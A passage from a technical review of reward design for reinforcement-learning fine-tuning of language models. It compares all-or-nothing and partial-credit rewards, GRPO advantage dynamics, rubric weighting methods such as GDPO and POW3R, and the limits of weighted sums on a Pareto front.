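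Those percentages measure how many answers receive some reward, not how much a model learns from them. Partial credit gives the model a signal where it had none, but learning from that signal may not lead it to satisfy every constraint.

### How partial credit can slow learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed models that are much more likely to produce a partly correct response than a fully correct one. In the simplest version of their setting, each response $y$ has a score $s(y)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(y)$. Training changes each score at the rate

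$$\frac{d}{dt}\,s(y) = \pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - \bar r\,],$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. A common response can therefore gain faster than a rare one that earns more.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a response that meets both of two constraints, a 30% chance of writing one that meets only the first, and a 1% chance of writing each of 69 responses that meet neither. The average pass-rate reward is 0.16. Under this reward, the half-correct response's score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the fully correct response's score rises at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about twelve times as slowly. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the chance of a fully correct response falls at first. Under the all-pass reward, that chance rises from the start.

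Shang and colleagues proved that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem covers a single prompt with one best response, one middling response, and others that earn less than the starting average. It assumes that training uses exact gradients and that raising one response's score has no direct effect on another's. If the best response starts with a small enough probability $p$, training takes longer when the middling response gets its true reward than when it gets the lowest possible reward, and the difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. Training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the lowest one. The guaranteed ratio therefore grows only as the thirteenth root of $1/p$, although the actual ratio may be larger.

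Exact gradients account for every possible response, including those the model almost never produces, while GRPO uses only the responses it samples. In the example above, a group of eight would contain the fully correct response about 8% of the time, and the all-pass reward would produce no update from the other groups. The theorem therefore leaves out the main problem that partial credit is meant to solve. However, Shang and colleagues found similar trends in simulations with sampled gradients.

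The outcome also depends on how similar the responses are. Training on the middling response need not delay the model in reaching the best one if it also makes the best one more likely. If it makes the best response less likely, the delay is longer and the model may never reach that response.

Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that all had the same two formatting constraints. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the all-pass reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model started out much better at one constraint, it sometimes learned only that one under partial credit but learned both under the all-pass reward. In other such runs, it learned both quickly under partial credit even when the all-pass reward failed. When the model started out meeting the two constraints at similar rates, both rewards tended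 to work.

Once every response meets the easier constraint, partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards are equivalent under GRPO, because rewards of 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Any harm from partial credit must therefore occur earlier, while responses that meet only the easier constraint are becoming more common.

### Comparisons on written instructions

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using another model to check each response against a list of criteria. The share of test responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% before training to 58.1% with the all-pass reward and 53.6% with the pass-rate reward. A hybrid reward, the average of the two, reportedly gave 55.7%.

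The hybrid's printed average is probably a mistake. Its scores on the three parts of the benchmark are 55.7, 53.3 and 49.5, which average 52.8, but the printed average seems to repeat the first score. If 52.8 is correct, the hybrid did worse than either of the rewards it combined, and a stricter reward does not always give a better result.

The averages also hide large differences between the parts:

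| Reward | Complex single-turn instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| All-pass | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 |
| Pass-rate | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 |

The pass-rate reward did best on instructions from earlier turns, but left the model worse at complex single-turn instructions than before training. He et al. call this comparison preliminary, and it is not enough to support a general preference for strict rewards.

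Wen and colleagues got the opposite result with two smaller models. Many of their constraints apply to parts of a response, such as every paragraph, and are hard to meet in full, so they also tested a reward that measures how badly a response violates each constraint. They divide the size of the violation by a typical scale for that constraint to get $v$, and the constraint's score is $e^{-3v}$. For example, if a 120-word answer has a limit of 100 words and the scale is 100, then $v = 0.2$ and the score is $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. When a constraint covers several parts of the response, its score is the geometric mean of the parts' scores.

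Simply averaging these scores would let near misses outweigh a constraint that a response fully meets. Suppose response X meets two of four constraints and scores 0.9 on each of the others, while response Y meets three and scores 0.2 on the fourth. The plain averages are 0.95 for X and 0.80 for Y. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues use

$$R = \frac{m + \bar g}{n},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints met, $n$ is the total, and $\bar g$ is the average score on the failed constraints, or 0 if there are none. Since $\bar g$ is always below 1, near misses can never be worth as much as meeting one more constraint. X now gets 0.725 and Y still gets 0.80. Meeting one constraint can still make up for failing another, as under the pass-rate reward.

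All their rewards used the same training data and constraint-checking method. The averages below cover four benchmarks. Complete success is the percentage of prompts in their own test set on which the model met every constraint.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B average | Qwen3-4B complete success | Qwen3-8B average | Qwen3-8B complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 5.2 | 42.2 | 7.2 |
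| All-pass | 47.3 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 14.2 |
| Pass-rate | 50.0 | 12.8 | 53.3 | 17.7 |
| Graded, plain average | 51.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 16.0 |
| Graded, with the rule above | 52.8 | 15.3 | 55.2 | 19.6 |

With plain averaging, the 8B model achieved complete success less often under the graded reward than under the pass-rate reward, but with the rule it did so more often. Throughout training, finer rewards also left fewer pairs of responses tied. But scores were still rising when training stopped, so these results don't show which reward would do best in a longer run.

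A third comparison gave mixed results. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trained three models with each reward and tested them on seven measures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the all-pass reward did better on all seven. Its complete-success score on IFBench, a benchmark of checkable constraints, was 32.0, against 28.2 for the pass-rate reward. For Qwen3-4B, the all-pass reward did better on three measures and the pass-rate reward on four, mostly by small margins. For Llama3.2-3B, the all-pass reward did much better on IFEval, where complete success was 76.2 against 68.2, but the pass-rate run had become unstable and its accuracy had dropped sharply during training.

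*Rubrics to Tokens* suggests that the instability arose because responses that meet different constraints can earn the same reward. A version that also estimated which words were responsible for each pass or failure stayed stable. That fits the explanation, but the extra information could have helped in other ways.

### Code generation

In programming, tests replace the judge. Li and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO, a similar method that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt (pass@1) and with 16 attempts (pass@16).

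| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-pass | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, all-pass | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward gave the first model a clear early lead over the all-or-nothing reward, but it later disappeared. The early lead was weaker with RLOO, perhaps because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences between failed programs. By the end, the pass-rate reward had no reliable advantage on pass@1 and was about two points behind on pass@16 in every run. It didn't help the model solve a new set of problems either. With GRPO, the first model had the same result, solved or failed, on 97%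 of training problems under both rewards. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help.

Li and colleagues first checked whether programs tended to pass or fail all the tests together, which would have kept partial credit from providing a varied signal. They found that the signal was varied. Among groups whose programs didn't all get the same reward, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards.

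They then tested whether the updates made correct programs more likely. Using an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run, they selected problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs was correct. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, supplied a correct program for 392 of these problems. For each problem, Li and colleagues made one small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct one:

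$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's parameters before and after the update. A positive value means the update made the correct program more likely.

The changes clustered around zero. As a control, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group, and the changes became clearly more positive under both rewards. The probe could therefore detect progress when it occurred.

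To find out why the updates had so little effect, they repeated the probe with one failed program at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some programs' updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the updates partly cancelled out.

They asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program on the 392 problems with the correct one. The model separated nearly correct programs, which a small fix could repair, from dead ends, such as programs that used the wrong algorithm, were tailored to the tests or ran too slowly. On 225 of those problems (57.4%), the pass-rate reward gave a positive advantage to at least one dead end and a negative advantage to at least one nearly correct program. GRPO would therefore make the dead end more likely and the nearly correct program less likely.

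Dead ends and nearly correct programs both appeared on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36.5%), the highest-scoring dead end passed more tests than the highest-scoring nearly correct program. Li and colleagues call this a *reversal*. In one example, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow, so it outscored a program that was closer to the correct method but contained a logical error.

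Both percentages depend on the judge's labels, but the reversal rate is much less sensitive to them. It stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% across seven other combinations of judge and prompt. Across the same combinations, the share of problems on which a dead end gained while a nearly correct program lost fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%, so 57.4% is the highest of eight estimates. The problem is common even at the lowest estimate of 21.5%.

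The probe explains the lack of a lasting gain from partial credit better than it explains the lower pass@16. When a group contains no correct program, the all-pass reward also makes no progress, because its update is exactly zero. Partial credit may have lowered the score because it also rewards some failed programs in groups that contain a correct one, but the probe didn't test this. The probe also measured only how a single update affected one correct program per problem, so it could have missed the model becoming more likely to write a different correct program.

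### Hybrid rewards, two-stage training and easier tasks

A hybrid reward keeps partial credit but makes complete success worth more. Under GRPO, He and colleagues' equal mixture has much the same effect as the large $K$ in the previous section. If programs A, B and C are in a group with a correct program, A's advantage is −0.24, compared with +0.30 under the pass-rate reward. But the hybrid does not correct misleading updates in groups with no correct program, the groups that Li and colleagues examined.

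*Two-stage training* starts with the pass-rate reward and later switches to the all-pass reward. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it performed almost the same as using the all-pass reward throughout. After 256 updates with partial credit and 512 without, their first model scored 40.6 on pass@1 and 57.8 on pass@16, compared with 40.6 and 57.6 for all-pass training.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, describe a case where training succeeded only when partial credit came first and the all-pass reward second. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles in an invented programming language, where a program has to recognise tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The all-pass reward alone produced no progress. The pass-rate reward alone helped at first but levelled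 off after about 100 steps, with less than 0.01% of programs passing every test. When they switched to the all-pass reward after a warm-up with partial credit, the share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to almost 100%.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the training problems, so the all-pass reward had successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues' model needed partial credit before it could solve any. Sun and colleagues' puzzles also came from a single family, so a strategy that solved one would probably help with the rest. These explanations are conjectures, because the two experiments also used different tasks and models. Sun and colleagues' experiment does show clearly that neither reward worked alone and that using one after the other worked.

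Starting with easier tasks is another way to get more complete successes. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, broke instructions down into versions with one to five constraints and trained on them in that order. With a single pass/fail constraint, the all-pass and pass-rate rewards are identical, so a designer can avoid sparse rewards at the start without letting one constraint compensate for another. Removing this curriculum lowered one model's scores by 1.9 to 4.0 points on five benchmarks. Ren and colleagues averaged the constraint scores throughout, so they didn't test whether a curriculum would let the all-pass reward match or outperform averaging.

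### Why the results disagree

One plausible explanation is that the models differed in how often they succeeded before training. An all-pass reward is less sparse for a model that already succeeds fairly often. The table lists the instruction-following results in order of success rate before training. Figures are percentages of test prompts with complete success. The first two rows use Wen and colleagues' own test set, and the others use AdvancedIF.

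| Study and model | Before training | All-pass | Pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 14.2 | 17.7 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, Llama3.2-3B | 33.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| He and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick | 51.4 | 58.1 | 53.6 |

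The pass-rate reward does better in the two rows with the lowest starting rates, and the all-pass reward does better in three of the other four. But the rates come from test prompts rather than training prompts, and the studies differ in many other ways, so the idea that starting rates caused this pattern is still a conjecture. Wen and colleagues' results also partly contradict it. Switching from the all-pass to the pass-rate reward raised the average score by 3.9 points for their 8B model but only 2.7 for their 4B model, which started lower and so should have gained more from partial credit. Shang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They varied the gap between the starting rates of two constraints and found that a large gap can make partial credit fail, but doesn't always.

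The number of constraints doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Longer lists should favour partial credit because complete success is rarer, but AdvancedIF has six to ten criteria per conversation on average, and Wen and colleagues' prompts have about five constraints. None of these comparisons varied only the length of the list.

Correlation between constraints matters too, because if they are always met or failed together, the pass rate adds nothing to the all-pass verdict. Li and colleagues ruled this out for their code tests by checking the variety of rewards. Wen and colleagues found that the pass-rate reward left far fewer tied responses than the all-pass reward, which rules it out for their prompts too. But neither this comparison nor the overall scores show how strong the correlation was. Before training, Qwen3-4B met 40.6% of the constraints in Wen and colleagues' test set.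 If constraints were independent and every prompt had the average number, it would meet all of them on about 1.3% of prompts, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Correlation could explain the gap, but so could the prompts with only one or two constraints.

He and colleagues suggest that judge errors made their pass-rate reward noisier. They didn't test this, and there are reasons to expect either reward to be the noisier one. A single judge error can reduce a perfect response's all-pass reward to zero but lowers its pass rate only a little. On the other hand, judge errors can give equally good responses different pass rates, and GRPO enlarges these random differences when it divides by the standard deviation. The all-pass reward would usually give incomplete responses the same score of zero. Judge noise can't be the whole explanation, because partial credit also failed to help in Li and colleagues'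 experiments, where the rewards came from running tests.

He and colleagues also suggest that the all-pass reward did better because their benchmark counts only complete success. The other studies give this idea little support. If matching the reward to the metric were decisive, the all-pass reward should have done better on complete success, and the pass-rate reward on the percentage of individual constraints met. But the pass-rate reward did better on both in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and the all-pass reward did better on both kinds of measure with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rubrics to Tokens*.

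The value of partial credit may also depend on what a partly correct response has in common with a correct one. Learning to meet a word limit may help a model learn to meet a word limit and a formatting rule together, but learning to pass most of the tests with the wrong algorithm may not help it find the right one. This explanation fits the contrast between Wen and colleagues' results and Li and colleagues', and is consistent with Shang and colleagues' theorem about similar responses. It doesn't explain why the all-pass reward did better for He and colleagues, unless their criteria were less separable than Wen and colleagues' constraints. Li and colleagues' probe could test the explanation on written instructions by measuring whether updates from responses that meet only some constraints increase the probability of one that meets them all.

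## What weights do once the reward reaches the optimiser

The all-pass and pass-rate rewards count every constraint equally. Designers who care more about some constraints usually give them larger weights. But doubling a constraint's weight often doesn't double its influence, because that also depends on how much the responses differ on that constraint.

### The value of a swing

In decision analysis, a weight in a sum measures the value of moving one attribute from its worst level to its best, compared with doing the same for the other attributes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) calls this a *swing weight* and distinguishes it from an *importance weight*, which reflects how much someone cares about the attribute in general.

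Monat's example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The buyer is choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900, and the Accord is the best on everything except price. If the buyer scores each attribute from 0 for the worst of these cars to 10 for the best, the $200 price difference spans the full 10 points, and the Cavalier wins easily.

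If value rises in a straight line with the attribute, shrinking the range from $R$ to $r$ should multiply the weight by $r/R$, after which all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A price weight chosen for cars that differ by $4,000 should therefore fall to a twentieth, before rescaling, for cars that differ by $200. Monat's adjusted weights reverse the result:

| Weights | Price | Fuel economy | Performance | Style | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
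|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By importance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Adjusted for range | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

People who set weights themselves adjust them too little when the options change. Two studies that Monat reviews found averages of 0.34 on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment. Monat therefore recommends fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst levels the buyer can imagine, so that the weights can stay the same when the options change.

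Although a pass/fail constraint has a fixed range, its influence under GRPO still depends on whether its score varies within a group. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so a constraint that every response in the group meets has no influence, whatever its weight.

### Fixed weights and a judge's overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set weights by importance. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a language model wrote a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and labelled each criterion. Essential criteria got a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A second language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their combined weight divided by the rubric's total weight. Meeting four optional criteria therefore more than makes up for failing an essential one. Dividing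 by the total makes rewards comparable across questions but doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because all answers to a question share the same total.

They compared this explicit sum with an implicit method, in which the judge read the whole list with its labels and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, using GRPO and 16 answers per question. The single score gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that scored answers without a rubric, its relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench (medical conversations with physician-written criteria) and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions).

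A judge that gives one score can account for interactions between criteria, which a sum can't, but nobody can see which trade-offs the judge made. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to the practitioner.

Another of their experiments suggests the criteria matter more than the weights. Removing the labels unexpectedly raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

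### Normalising before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) examines what happens when GRPO receives the sum of several rewards. Suppose there are two pass/fail rewards and the model writes two responses. If the first response fails both checks and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation, dividing by $N-1$, is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2. Each total's distance from the average doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

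Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results. Any weights come in after the normalisation:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A reward on which all the responses agree contributes zero. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that the updates don't grow as the designer adds rewards. Before that last step, the two methods compare as follows:

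| Total rewards | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Both methods favour the better response in every row. Only GDPO gives a larger update when one response is better on two rewards instead of one.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish between responses with equal totals, which is possible with three or more rewards but doesn't happen in their two-reward example. The example has three responses, which score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel and all three advantages are still zero. The same happens with any two equally weighted pass/fail rewards whenever all the totals in a group are equal.

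Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to call the right external functions in the right format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, using GDPO instead of GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of outputs in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less, from 39.2% to 40.9% on accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% on format. When Liu and colleagues instead added the rewards first and left out the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never used the correct format.

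The ranges of the rewards suggest another explanation for these gains. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it can change the plain sum six times as much. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, which also changes their relative weights. Running GRPO with a heavier format weight would show how much of the improvement comes from that change.

The mathematics experiments used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems, followed by the percentage of responses over the limit.

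| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

Across five benchmarks and three models, models trained with GDPO were more accurate than those trained with GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. They exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. On AIME, however, training with either method made every model less accurate.

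When DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on code with a pass-rate reward and a length reward, the average share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO across all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the models trained by the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO model produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. These figures measure the average share of tests passed, not how often a program passed every test. In a later comparison on coding, GDPO trailed simpler rewards.

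### Why an easy objective can dominate

In the mathematics runs, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. With the correctness weight fixed at 1, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only lowering it to 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, a length weight of $w$ gives the short ones a reward of $w$ and the long ones 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which is proportional to $w$, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so a small weight makes the update smaller. But correctness contributes nothing in this group, so the whole update still favours shorter answers, and a smaller weight may do little more than delay the shift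 towards them.

A plain sum also gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. Liu and colleagues fixed this with a *conditioned reward*, which pays for the easier objective only if the harder one reaches a threshold. Here, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct:

| Answer | Plain sum | Conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
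| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

When all the answers are wrong, the group now produces no update. This is the same remedy as for output that must parse.

With the conditioned reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only the GDPO result was higher than the model's 55.4% accuracy before training. But more responses exceeded the length limit, 29.2% under GRPO and 12.3% under GDPO. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, because lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

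Conditioning is appropriate only if the easier objective has no value when the harder one fails. Someone who pays for every token might prefer a short wrong answer to a long wrong one, and the conditioned reward does not reflect that preference.

### Moving weight to criteria that separate the responses

A criterion can matter a great deal to users yet teach the model nothing at its current stage. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often this happens. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts. All responses in a group met the same 17–26% of the criteria, and none met another 20–33%. These two kinds of criteria carried 45–51% of the weight, and the human-assigned weights were almost unrelated to how much the responses differed on each criterion.

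Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but adjusts them during training:

1. After each pass through the training data, it computes the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion. This is highest when half the responses pass.
2. It divides this by the weighted average for criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or style.
3. It averages the result with 1 and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
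4. It moves the criterion's current multiplier a fifth of the way towards this value.

Suppose a category has two criteria with equal human weights, and half the responses meet the first while all meet the second. The multipliers move towards about 1.48 and 0.67, which would give the first criterion 69% of the category's weight. Each category's total weight stays the same.

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on a new set of 10,000 tasks with images and three on HealthBench, with three runs for each reward. The table shows one model from each group of three. The score is based on the criteria met, and complete success means meeting every required criterion.

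| Reward | Images, score | Images, complete success | HealthBench, score | HealthBench, complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 14.7 | 28.0 | 4.2 |
| All-pass | 42.8 | 14.6 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| Fixed weighted sum | 47.1 | 17.9 | 29.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed weights, equal categories | 47.9 | 18.7 | 30.5 | 4.6 |
| POW3R | 48.8 | 20.2 | 32.7 | 5.4 |

POW3R had the highest score for all six models. It beat the reward with fixed weights and equal categories by 0.8 to 2.2 points, which is the fairest comparison because POW3R also balances the categories. On complete success, it was slightly behind one of the fixed-weight rewards for two of the three HealthBench models. The all-pass reward left all six models about where they started, which adds to the evidence that it is too sparse when complete success is rare.

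Tyagi and colleagues also report that, for one model, POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, but they compared it with the slower of the two fixed-weight rewards. Compared with the faster one, the ratio was between 2 and 3.5. These ratios are rough because the measurements were 83 steps apart.

A criterion on which all responses agree shifts every reward by the same amount, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The finding that about half the weight is on such uninformative criteria is therefore less serious than it sounds. POW3R makes a difference by changing the relative weights of the criteria on which responses disagree. It can also separate responses that a fixed sum would tie.

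An outside comparison supports a modest benefit from POW3R. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B once with POW3R and once with ordinary GRPO. The model trained with POW3R met about 0.9 percentage points more criteria, averaged over four datasets. They also found that all eight responses in a group got the same verdict on 52% to 81% of criteria, so such agreement is common beyond the data that Tyagi and colleagues used.

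### Training on one group of criteria at a time

Another option is to keep the criteria in separate groups and train on one group at a time. Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, divides HealthBench's criteria into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. At each stage of training, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met in only one of these groups.

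Lan trained four Qwen3 models on 4,000 examples and tested them on another 1,000. The baseline used a weighted sum of all the criteria and the same number of updates.

| Model | Weighted sum | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each step also took roughly half as long, presumably because the judge had fewer criteria to check. The judge that provided the training rewards also scored these tests, which may have inflated the results. When Lan used a smaller judge to train a model on the weighted sum, that judge scored the model 0.85, but the larger judge scored it only 0.63.

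Lan argues that the alternating method does better because it doesn't average the groups' rewards, which would reduce variance. If the groups' rewards vary equally and are equally but imperfectly correlated, their weighted average varies less than any one of them. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the variance was 0.10 for the full sum and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate groups. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't in itself produce smaller advantages. The alternating method also trains each group equally, whereas the baseline gives more influence to groups with more total weight, so some of the gain may come from this change in weighting.

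The order of the groups matters too. Lan tried a search that trains briefly on each group, picks the one that gives the best test result, and then trains fully on it before searching again. For Qwen3-4B, fixed random orders averaged 0.712, while searches using 20% and 30% of the data reached 0.738 and 0.746. The longer search increased total training time by about 30%. Every search ended up using each group three times in 15 stages, so only the order had changed.

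### Effective weights that depend on the group

GDPO still sums the normalised test rewards, so it ranks responses that the tests leave incomparable. Suppose programs A, B and C have results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests, where 1 is a pass. Each test splits the group two to one, so all three have the same standard deviation. GDPO then gives advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by $N$ and the batch step is left out. The pass-rate reward gives the same advantages, so B is still below A and level with C.

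If a share $p_k$ of the group passes test $k$, the test's effective weight under GDPO is

$$\frac{w_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}.$$

Adding a correct program to the group changes these weights. Three of the four programs now pass the first test and two pass each of the others, so the effective weights become 2.31, 2 and 2. Program B's advantage is now −1.73 and C's is −1.42, so C ranks above B even though neither program has changed.

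POW3R also makes weights depend on the current policy, but it pushes them in the opposite direction. *RuACT* (2026) includes a simpler version of POW3R as a baseline, which multiplies each weight by $1 + 2p(1-p)$. The table compares its weights with GDPO's, taking a criterion that half the group passes as 1:

| Responses that pass, out of 16 | GDPO | Simplified POW3R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.74 |
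| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2.07 | 0.74 |

When only one response differs from the rest on a criterion, GDPO gives that criterion more weight and the simplified POW3R gives it less. GDPO and POW3R each outperformed their baselines in most of their own tests, so those tests don't establish whether more or less weight is better.

Yazdani and colleagues make a theoretical case for changing weights during training. They assume that all criteria measure a single underlying quality, and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is known. They prove that if the criteria differ in difficulty, or in how sharply they separate good responses from bad ones, no fixed weights give the most informative reward at every level of quality. But their first assumption rules out trade-offs between criteria. When objectives conflict, changing the weights also changes which compromise the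 model learns, and under GDPO a different mix of responses in the group can be enough to cause that change.

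## Compromises that no set of weights selects

Adjusting the weights can move a model from one compromise to another, but no set of weights selects certain compromises. Suppose a system can summarise a document in three ways, and a designer scores each for completeness and brevity. A full summary scores (1, 0), a one-line summary scores (0, 1) and a paragraph scores (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, and a designer who needs some of both qualities would choose the paragraph.

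Let $w$ be the weight on completeness and $1-w$ the weight on brevity. The weighted sum is $w$ for the full summary, $1-w$ for the one-line summary and 0.4 for the paragraph. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so either the full summary or the one-line summary always beats the paragraph. If the paragraph scored 0.6 on both criteria, it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

A graph with one axis per objective shows the difference. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards to the last position where it still touches an option. The paragraph lies in a hollow, below the line that joins the two extremes, so the sliding line always touches an extreme last. Das and Dennis (1997) use a similar geometrical argument in *A Closer Look at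 Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* to explain why weighted sums reach all parts of the front only if it has no hollows. Points that no weights select are called *unsupported*. Vamplew and colleagues had them in mind when they argued that linear weighting limits which solutions an agent can find.

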